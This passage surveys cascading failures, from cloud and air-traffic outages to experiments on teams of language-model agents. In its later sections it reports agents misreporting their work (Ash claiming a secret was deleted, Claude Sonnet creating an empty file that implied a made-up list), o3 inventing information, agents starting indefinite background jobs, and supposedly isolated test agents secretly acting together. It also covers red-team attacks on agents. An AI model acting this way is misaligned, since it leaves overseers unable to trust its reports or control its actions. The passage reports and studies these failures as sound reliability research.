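The usual protections against these failures are well known, and each has a cost.

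A timeout limits how long a program waits for a reply, so that waiting requests do not use up its memory and connections. If the limit is too short, a small slowdown makes many requests time out, and the retries can turn the slowdown into an outage. Amazon's engineers often choose an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the limit to the time within which 99.9% of replies normally arrive. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a service with a limit of about 20 milliseconds, which was too short to open a new secure connection, so some requests timed out whenever a new server joined.

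Programs can also wait longer after each failed attempt, varying the wait randomly so that they do not all retry at once. Retrying at only one layer would cut the 64 calls on the database to four, although a failure near the database would then force the whole chain to repeat its work. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that longer waits eliminated the failure in their simulation. They preferred to have the server answer first-time requests before retries, which also eliminated the failure but did not make customers wait longer.

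A retry budget limits the total number of retries a client can make. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a version that is now standard in its software development kits. Each retry uses up tokens from a limited supply and each successful request adds some back, so retries slow down when most calls are failing. Each client has its own budget, so many clients together can still send a large number of retries. Google suggests a limit of 60 retries a minute for each process, but a thousand processes within that limit could still send 1,000 retries a second.

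A circuit breaker in software works much like a trading halt in a stock market. When too many calls to a service fail, the client stops calling it for a while. This relieves an overloaded service, but it can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose one of a database's ten sections fails, and 10% of a client's calls fail as a result. If the client's limit is 5%, it will stop using all ten sections. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, therefore considers a breaker that blocks retries but not first attempts. The Amazon Builders' Library adds that breakers are difficult to test and can slow recovery considerably.

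Load shedding ended the collapse of AWS's lease manager, but requests to start new servers kept failing for hours because engineers were deliberately rejecting them and could lift the limits only gradually. The cut in traffic may also need to be drastic. In an example from Google, a service that handles 10,000 requests a second crashes at 11,000, and lowering the traffic to 9,000 does not help. If only a tenth of the servers stay up long enough to do any work, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover.

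Some engineers divide a service into cells, which are complete copies that each handle a share of the customers. With ten cells, a bug triggered by one customer's request should affect about a tenth of the customers. Each cell needs its own spare capacity for busy periods, and all the cells depend on whatever directs customers to the right one. Cells also run the same software, so a faulty update can still disable them all unless the company releases it to one cell at a time. CrowdStrike released its faulty update to its customers all at once. A single forgotten dependency can also let a failure spread between cells, as it can between AWS's regions.

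Static stability is a system's ability to keep running in its current state when something it depends on fails. AWS's running virtual servers behaved this way in October 2025. The protection is temporary, because a system in this condition cannot grow or replace broken parts. It also fails if automation responds to the outage by changing the system. When credentials expired on some Redshift clusters, software tried to move them to new virtual servers but could not start them, and the clusters became unavailable. The last of them recovered more than a day after DynamoDB did.

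AWS switched off its Planner and Enactor automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to test the lease manager's recovery. Testing recovery matters because systems do much more work while recovering than on an ordinary day. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulations to predict the conditions in which a service is vulnerable, so that engineers can find them before an outage.

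### Two outages in November 2026

A year later, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, stopped all departures. Both failures followed work on a shared network.

Microsoft's failure began on 12 November 2026 in gateway servers, which handle connections to its Microsoft 365 office services. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna gave the company's explanation, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A fix released in July had introduced a defect that could make a busy gateway server stop responding. Microsoft had installed the fix in stages over several weeks and then seen no problem for more than three months. Its tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

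Microsoft maintains two gateway systems with different designs so that a service can switch if one has trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat and meeting service moved to the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was offline for an unrelated reason. The extra traffic and the missing capacity together exposed the defect when American users were busiest. Having two designs is a good defence against a bug in one gateway, but this move sent more traffic to the gateway with the bug.

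As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to others, which then failed too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that over 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the same share for North America only. Partitions in the network should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working. Servers that engineers brought back met a backlog of traffic and failed again, much as AWS's lease manager had, although in Microsoft's case the original defect was also still present. Engineers had to restart each server, install a correction and restart it again before returning it to service.

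The Microsoft outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI systems to Microsoft email returned errors. Microsoft found no business messages that were permanently lost. Email is loosely coupled, since a mail server can hold a message and try again later. Microsoft doubled the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists the planned changes, which include making failure zones smaller and dividing up the gateway's capacity.

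The FAA's trouble started with a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old equipment. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that an attempt to install the router in October had failed. When a technician returned on 13 November, the main fibre-optic line had an undetected defect. The technician continued despite difficulties, and the installation sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

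Older equipment elsewhere became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first said the problem affected all the regional control centres, but the FAA later put the number at 17 of 22. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and a radar site in Texas, another suspected source. The network stabilised, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours after the stop began.

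The ground stop was a form of load shedding. Some radio and radar links still worked, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely while controllers had no new departures to handle. Passengers faced more than 18,000 cancellations over three days, though the stop did not cause all of them. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) describes it as the second national stop since September 2001. The first, in 2023, happened after contract workers accidentally deleted critical files.

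The companies disagree about the cause. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. The manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said it had received no such request. On 2 December Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network and accused the company of withholding records, which L3Harris denied. The FAA has switched off the function involved on more than 60 other routers and suspended further installations.

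On the day of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said it had no connection to Microsoft's outage, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). He spoke before the investigations, but later accounts support his statement, since one failure began with a defect in Microsoft's gateway code and the other with a router in Arkansas. Microsoft also ruled out a cyberattack and AI as causes of its outage.

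Separate organisations can still fail for a shared reason. The following Tuesday, an internal network at the National Security Agency went down. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI tools had helped find the weaknesses being repaired, and organisations everywhere were installing the repairs at about the same time. Neither Microsoft nor the FAA has blamed the repairs for its outage.

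## Experiments on teams of language-model agents

The programs in the AWS and Microsoft outages did fixed jobs and exchanged data in fixed formats. Agents built on language models write to one another in ordinary language, where a false sentence looks much like a true one, so a team can fail while every agent is still running and answering. Agent teams are easier to study than power grids or banks because researchers can connect the same models in several ways, give every team the same tasks and count the failures.

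### Five ways to connect agents

A team's wiring determines which agents can read which messages. Most studies compare some of these five arrangements:

- One agent does everything itself and keeps a single record of its steps.
- Isolated agents work on the task without contact, and a program joins their answers together.
- A coordinator divides the job among workers, who report only to the coordinator. The team that produced the financial analysis in the first section had this form.
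- Peers read one another's messages and debate for several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid has a coordinator, but its workers can also write to one another.

A team with a coordinator is a centralized system even though many agents share the work, because the whole team stops if the coordinator does. Teams of isolated agents or of peers are closer to distributed systems.

### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

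Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared all five arrangements in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (This is a different group from the one that counted how often language models share wrong answers.) The current version covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among the strongest of 2025. Every arrangement had the same prompts and tools, and a budget of about 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning on each task.

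The table gives the share of tasks that a single agent completed and how much higher or lower that share was for two kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Isolated agents | Coordinator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
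| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the gain of 80.8% means success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Peers did best on web research (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%). Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent when averaged over all tasks and wirings. The figures for software repair and command-line work are less certain because each combination had only 20 tasks.

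Teams did best on financial analysis because agents can work on its parts independently. One can study regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Teams did worst on making objects in Minecraft, a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

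Coordination also uses up the token budget. One agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44. If both spent 4,800 tokens, the single agent averaged about 670 tokens per turn and the team about 110, which left the team little room for careful reasoning in each turn. However, the budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues also report about five times as many successes per token for one agent as for hybrid teams, at nearly the same success rate, so by that count the hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens. Perhaps the budget covered reasoning but not messages.

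Kim and colleagues report that extra agents bring little or no benefit on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They consider this their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that. The term in their statistical model that passes their strictest checks shows only that teams do well on tasks that one agent also does well. The term for diminishing returns from extra agents is only suggestive after they correct for testing many factors at once.

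Researchers disagree about whether teams help at all. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions that require several facts. With equal thinking budgets, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team, unless something impaired its ability to use the text in front of it. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. Sceptics point out that a summary cannot contain more information about a question than the text it summarises, so a handoff between agents can lose information but never add any. Supporters point out that a system completed a million-step task without error by giving each step to a separate model call, and that no single agent has come close to this.

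The sceptics' proofs assume that an agent's accuracy doesn't depend on how much text it has to keep track of. If accuracy falls as the text grows, handing over a short summary may lose less accuracy than carrying on alone. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also examines when several parallel attempts are better than one agent thinking for longer. In its simplest example, parallel attempts cannot reduce the failure rate below the part that all attempts share, which is the beta-factor again. Suppose each attempt fails 10% of the time, and a single agent still fails 2% of the time however long it thinks. If 5% of the attempts' failures are shared, enough parallel attempts can bring the failure rate close to 0.5%, which is better than the single agent. If 30% are shared, they cannot get below 3%, so the single agent is better.

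### Why 17.2 is not a failure rate

People often repeat a claim from Kim and colleagues that isolated agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. The study has two measures of amplification, and they differ greatly.

Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the failure rate of one agent. One agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, so it failed on 53.4%. Teams of isolated agents failed on 63.0%, so their task-level amplification was 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18. Trace-level amplification is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the record of a run.

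| Wiring | Success rate | Task-level, from the success rates | Trace-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Coordinator and workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

The paper reports task-level amplification of about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than its success rates imply. By either measure, how the agents were connected changed the chance of failure modestly.

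The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because 17.2 times 53.4% is more than 900%. If n isolated agents each fail with probability p, and one failure makes the team fail, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is never more than n × p, so three agents can fail at most three times as often as one, however rarely each fails. It is unclear what the figure does measure. Isolated agents have the highest score for extra work from coordination failures, although they do not coordinate and the study's own classification of errors records no coordination failures for them.

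Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level measure did not significantly predict success after controlling for a team's other characteristics (p = 0.658). If the measure had no effect, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about two-thirds of the time. They conclude that efficiency and coordination overhead better explain the differences between wirings.

That test is not strong evidence against the measure either. The study gives each wiring a single error-amplification value for all tasks, so the regression has only five values and can hardly separate amplification from other differences between wirings. One combined term was significant (p = 0.022) before correction for testing 19 terms, but not after. It suggests that amplification does more harm on tasks where a single agent already does well.

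Direct counts of errors are more informative. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams with a coordinator or debating peers, and rose by 4.6% among isolated agents. Agents under a coordinator forgot or left out established information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for isolated agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, were most common in the hybrids, occurring in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator alone. The extra channels between workers added ways to fail, as Perrow would have expected.

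### One planted mistake

The mistakes in that study arose on their own. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead planted a single mistake and followed it through teams of three or four agents built with six popular software frameworks. They added the mistake, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, to the standing instructions of the first agent to act. An agent counted as affected if its work repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if the agent rejected it.

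In five of the six frameworks, every agent was affected by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% were. In chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, the notice spread one agent at a time. In teams with a coordinator, it reached the workers almost as soon as the coordinator adopted it. Peers who shared one conversation all had it within three messages. The mistake spread even in teams that included a reviewer to check the others' work.

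The conditions behind these results strongly favored the spread of a mistake, because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions and nothing else in the team's material seems to have contradicted the notice. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message. The claim usually survived into the final product in fewer than one run in eight, although the rate reached 47% for one framework on mathematical problems. How far a false statement spreads depends heavily on how much authority it seems to have.

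How far a mistake spread also depended on where in the team it started. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a mistake that started with the coordinator affected 100% of the team. One that started with a worker affected only 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

The coordinator seems to have filtered out most of the workers' mistakes, but part of the gap may exist because a coordinator calls on workers as it needs them, and some may never have had a turn. These teams had four agents, so one affected agent is already 25% of the team. If the rates are shares of agents, as they are elsewhere in the paper, then in many runs the mistake did not appear even in the work of the agent that had it.

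Xie and colleagues also argue that mistakes become harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of one round of affected work, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. Later corrections therefore have more to clean up, which is nearly true by definition, but the figures don't show that agents resist correction more strongly over time.

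### When does a mistake grow?

Xie and colleagues borrow their mathematical model from the study of epidemics. Let s be the probability that an agent holds the mistake. In each round, an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. Each agent that holds it also persuades any agent that reads its messages with probability β, the transmission rate. An agent avoids the mistake only if every sender fails to persuade it, so

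next s = (1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × (1 − the product, over all senders, of (1 − β × the sender's s))

At the start, s is small for every agent. The factor (1 − s) is then close to 1, and the chance of persuasion is close to the sum of the separate chances:

next s ≈ (1 − δ) × s + β × (the sum of the senders' s)

Whether s grows depends on how much the wiring multiplies that last sum. Mathematicians measure this by the spectral radius, ρ, which is the factor by which a network multiplies a signal in the long run if every agent keeps adding up what it receives and passing on the total. In each round the mistake is multiplied by about 1 − δ + β × ρ, so it grows if

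β × ρ > δ

In a team of five peers, each agent hears from the other four, so ρ is 4. In a team with a coordinator and four workers, the coordinator hears from four agents and each worker from one. If the coordinator's level is x and each worker's is y, then after one round of passing the coordinator's level is 4y and each worker's is x. Both levels grow by the same factor only when x is twice y. That factor is 2, so ρ is 2.

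In a one-way chain, the first agent receives no messages from other agents and the last agent sends none, so any signal eventually dies out and ρ is 0. The condition then requires 0 to be greater than the correction rate, which is impossible. According to the formula, no mistake can grow in a chain, however persuasive it is.

Xie and colleagues estimated both rates from tests with five agents.

| Five agents | ρ | β | δ | β × ρ | Condition met? | Agents affected after five rounds |
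|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | yes | 100% |
| Peers | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | yes | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | no | 92% |

The mistake reached 92% of the agents in the chain, even though the chain did not meet the condition for growth that continues round after round. That growth requires a loop through which a mistake can return to agents that passed it on. A chain has no loop, but a mistake can reach every agent by passing along just four links. If each link had one chance to transmit the mistake, with probability 0.92, it would reach the last agent 72% of the time (0.92⁴) and affect 85% of the team on average. The agents in the test had several rounds to pass it on, so 92% is not surprising.

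The condition can also be met when a mistake barely spreads. Xie and colleagues built a program that checks the claims in each message before passing it on. In a team of one coordinator and three workers, where ρ is about 1.73, the strictest version of the program reduced β from 0.42 to 0.04. With a correction rate of zero, the condition was still met, since βρ was about 0.07. But only 4% of the agents were affected by the end, because the mistake spread too slowly to reach many of them in a short run.

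The rates are rough. The five-agent tests tracked a random codeword rather than a false belief, so they measured how readily agents copy text. The model also assumed that every agent started with the same chance of holding the codeword, although the researchers had given it to only one. A good fit to the average curve is therefore weak evidence that the model describes how mistakes spread.

If the estimates are roughly right, though, correction alone would not help much. Even if every agent dropped the mistake after each round, which is a correction rate of 1, it would still spread in a team of five, because 1.34 and 1.48 are both greater than 1. To stop it at that correction rate, the transmission rate would have to fall below 0.5 in a team with a coordinator and below 0.25 among peers. Checking claims before other agents read them should therefore help more than asking agents to reconsider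 later.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem with chains by considering every route an error can take to the final answer. They measure how strongly each agent responds to errors in what it reads, multiply these responses along each route, and add up the results. A chain has one route, and a repeated exchange between two agents becomes a longer route with a definite end, so the method needs no assumption about the long run. Across six kinds of workflow and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models, their predictions of which set-ups were most sensitive to errors had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A standard regression that predicted sensitivity directly reached 0.47.

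### The coordinator as filter and as broadcaster

In Kim and colleagues' study a coordinator reduced errors, but in Xie and colleagues' tests a coordinator's mistake spread to the whole team. Both results follow from the coordinator's position. All the workers' results pass through it, so it can stop a worker's mistake, but it also gives the workers their instructions, so its own mistake reaches everyone.

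In an invented example, four workers each make a mistake on 10% of tasks. If they work in isolation and any mistake spoils the joint answer, the team fails 34% of the time. A coordinator that catches 80% of the workers' mistakes would cut this to about 8%, but the coordinator also makes mistakes when it divides up the work.

| Coordinator's own mistakes | Team fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 12% |
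| 10% | 17% |
| 29% | 34%, the same as without a coordinator |

An uncaught mistake by one worker damages about a quarter of the work, while a wrong plan from the coordinator can damage all of it. The average failure rate does not show this difference, as in the first section's comparison between one system and ten parts.

An older experiment supports the filtering half of this account. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) made one or more agents in a team produce errors. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in teams with an agent above the others, 10.5 points in teams of equals and 23.7 points in chains. The paper attributes this to the higher agent seeing several versions of the same answer, which lets it notice when one differs. An agent in a chain sees only one version.

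Evidence also supports the broadcasting half. *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, a 2026 paper, examined failures in four teams coordinated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human annotators blamed the coordinator for 67.7% of failures on average and the workers for the rest. The paper cautions that the coordinator is also blamed when it fails to repair a worker's mistake. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, a strong model improved the team more as a worker than as the coordinator. Both results can hold because a coordinator can cause most of the failures even if replacing it with a better model would prevent few of them.

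Filtering out errors also requires something to check results against. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a worker's error stays local if the coordinator compares the workers' results with independent evidence. It also warns that a coordinator's inaccurate summary can remove a correct finding. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), researchers planted hidden errors in a chain of tasks that a single Claude model worked through. The model recovered well when it also had the correct earlier value, but without that value it did little better than a system with no special means of recovery. Because one model simulated the whole team, the experiment shows how hard it is to notice a hidden error, not how several agents would behave.

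A coordinator may notice trouble and still not deal with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to their causes. A mistake typically passed through five recorded steps before anything visibly went wrong. Seventy-two runs ended with a wrong answer and only 23 with no answer, so whoever received the results would usually have had no sign of failure. In runs of Magentic-One, a system with a coordinator, the records nearly always contained evidence against the mistake, but the agents did not use it. The coordinator often noted in its log that the team was stuck in a loop, but these warnings did not lead to effective responses. The operators at Three Mile Island also had evidence of the leak and did not act on it in time.

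Some designs have no coordinator. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that post findings to a shared store and decide for themselves what to do next. This design kept working with up to 128 agents, while other designs gained little or got worse as agents were added. When the researchers added an agent that failed at every step, the healthy agents kept working and lost only the information that agent would have contributed. Agents could also leave and return without stopping the rest.

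The system failed gracefully, but this failure was easy to handle because the broken agent returned only error messages and so posted nothing that could mislead the others. Similarly, AWS's support centre was prepared for a system that did not respond but not for one that returned wrong data. An agent that confidently posted false claims to the shared store would be a harder test, because every agent reads the store and there is no coordinator to stop those claims.

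### A catalogue of failures

Mert Cemri and colleagues read records of teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Their paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), calls this classification the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They derived it from 150 records and then applied it to more than 1,600, from seven popular frameworks. People who classified the same records independently agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

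The 14 kinds fall into three groups, whose shares *Token Coherence* (2026) reports along with failure rates of 41% to 86.7%.

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its role or the task's requirements, or nobody has specified when to stop | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another has written, or the conversation drifts away from the task | 32.3% |
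| Checking the work | No agent checks the result, or the check is wrong | the remaining 23.5% |

Many of these failures involve no broken part. An agent can do competent work on the wrong question because another agent described the question badly. Cemri and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models will not be enough if a team's organisation is flawed. Leveson similarly argues that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better in every arrangement of agents, but their data can't show whether the organisational failures would remain with models much stronger than those of 2025.

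A failed run may contain several faults, and the classification does not show which of them caused the failure or whether a single agent would have succeeded at the same task. A large share of failures attributed to system design may simply mean that the frameworks of the time were immature.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later found the same failures in agent teams that estimated probabilities. In one case, an agent gave up the right answer because its peers criticised it. In another, a chain of agents produced a confident estimate because none of the later agents checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper matches the first case to MAST's failures between agents and the second to its failures of checking. Criticism from peers can therefore remove correct answers as well as mistakes, and the benefit of debate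 depends on which happens more often.

Other researchers think MAST covers too little. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 63% belonged to types that MAST does not include. When the researchers checked 50 of the reports individually, they judged that 39 did not fit MAST. MAST made finer distinctions about how agents coordinate, but the new classification covered more of the failures that occur when developers build, connect and maintain such systems. Someone who looked only at the agents' conversations would miss those failures.

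*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) identifies another limit of MAST. The agent teams behind it shared a coordinator and a workspace, so every agent was in effect working for the same person. Some of MAST's failures, such as losing the shared history of the conversation, cannot occur when each agent keeps its own record. Other failures appear only when agents hold private information and act for different people. An agent that withholds a fact from a teammate is failing in a shared team, but it may be doing its job if the fact is its owner's secret.

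## Agents with different owners in a shared environment

In those experiments, one research team chose the agents, gave them a common task and decided which messages each could read. Agents with different owners can meet without any such plan. For example, a shopper may send an agent to a company's customer-service page, where the company's own agent replies. Neither owner designed the pair or can test it as a whole.

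*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) provides early evidence on how common this is. Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, wrote the report for the Australian government, which has not committed to acting on it. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The agents were starting to interact anyway. Office assistants working for different employees found each other's changes in shared documents and calendars, and customers' agents were beginning to use services that companies had built for people.

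### How strangers' agents become coupled

Agents can affect one another through at least five channels, and only the first requires them to communicate directly.

- Messages. Even an agreed format does not guarantee an agreed meaning. In an example that Reid and colleagues invented, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents accept the order as valid.
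- Shared files and accounts. One agent changes a document, and another acts on it days later without knowing who made the change.
- Shared services. Suppose ten agents draw on an allowance of 1,000 requests a day and each makes 150 at a steady rate. The allowance runs out after 16 hours, and all ten stop.
- Prices. Agents that buy or sell react to one another's trades, as the trading programs did in the flash crash.
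- The model provider. Agents with different owners may run on the same company's model, so they share its faults and its outages.

Unlike power lines, agents can create new connections themselves. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, the agents published contact details for outside agents and registered themselves in public directories. A map of an agent's connections made when its owner first switches it on may therefore soon be out of date. Operators can also be wrong about which agents are separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that test agents at OpenAI that should have been working in isolation had communicated and acted together the month before.

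### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such agents in use. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual computer with lasting storage and, in most cases, an email account. The agents could run commands, rewrite their own instructions, and talk with people and one another on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 model and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

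Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, often by attacking them, but some failures resulted from fairly ordinary requests. The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not count the times nothing went wrong. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the software for scheduled tasks kept breaking.

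One agent's inability to delete an email led, over several days, to a broken email service, a false report and a public accusation, though the damage was slight. A researcher gave the agent, called Ash, a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting individual messages, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. The researcher approved, and Ash did the reset and reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had removed only the email setup on Ash's own computer. The message was still in the online mailbox, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The next day the owner asked Ash to post about what had happened, and it published its version on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

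The longest exchange in the study lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly as many as a dozen tasks used in the study of team arrangements by Kim, Gu and colleagues. A researcher had prompted it by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. Without being asked, the two agents also started a new project, a set of rules for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

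The researchers designed this test after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed stuck answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. Someone watching a busy channel may not be able to tell a runaway exchange from one that a person is driving.

A simple calculation shows why the number of agents matters here. When two agents always reply, each message causes one more, so the exchange never ends but does not grow. If three agents share a channel and each answers every message from the others, each message causes two more, and one greeting leads to 1,024 messages in the tenth round. With n agents that each answer a message with probability q, the average number of replies is

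λ = (n − 1) × q

This is the same λ as in the simple model of blackouts, and the exchange dies out if λ is below 1. If each agent answers only 2% of the messages it sees, λ is 0.78 with 40 agents, and conversations end. With 60 agents, λ is 1.18, and conversations can grow without limit even though each agent still answers only 2% of messages. Growth would be slower if agents answered several messages at once, and Shapira and colleagues did not observe such growth among their six agents.

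In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. In a separate test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. Ash described the mistake correctly but did not intervene, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

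The study also includes an example of how a shared model provider can couple agents. When researchers asked an agent running on Kimi about the imprisonment of a Hong Kong publisher, or about research on censorship in language models, its answers broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the provider. They demonstrate it for one agent, but other owners' agents that relied on the same provider could fail on the same questions.

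Being connected helped the agents in at least one case. A researcher had separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner told them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Without being told to discuss the requests, Doug warned Mira that they looked like an attempt to probe their computers, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future.

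A warning from another agent is less useful when both agents rely on the same evidence. In another test, Doug and Mira correctly rejected a claim that someone had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked the claim by asking the owner through one of those accounts. If the claim had been true, both would have been wrong, so Mira's agreement with Doug added almost no protection. Because they also had the same owner and underlying model, the test is weak evidence of how strangers' agents would treat each other's warnings.

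### The list that did not exist

The clearest example of a false belief spreading through shared files was unplanned. According to Reid and colleagues, it occurred in the AI Village in mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up a contact list of 93 people that o3 had made up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported list of 93 contacts, and did not report that the list was missing.

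After that, each agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them the list did not exist. One tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

The planted mistakes in Xie and colleagues' experiments spread most when they seemed authoritative, and here the file provided that authority. The file also outlasted any single conversation, so correcting one agent left it in place to mislead the next. Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure because the file misled them all in the same way, much as a wrong sensor reading would mislead three differently written programs.

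The AI Village had one operator, who could step in and later banned o3 for repeatedly spreading invented information. If the four agents had belonged to four companies, each company could have corrected only its own agent, and the file might have stayed where it was.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Populations of agents can also settle on shared habits even without a false statement to start them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tests this with a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents separately choose a name from the same list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds and does not know that it belongs to a larger population.

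Populations of 24 to 200 agents settled on a single name, although no agent could see the whole group or tell the others what to do. Across repeated runs, some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start. Testing each agent alone would have missed the group's preference.

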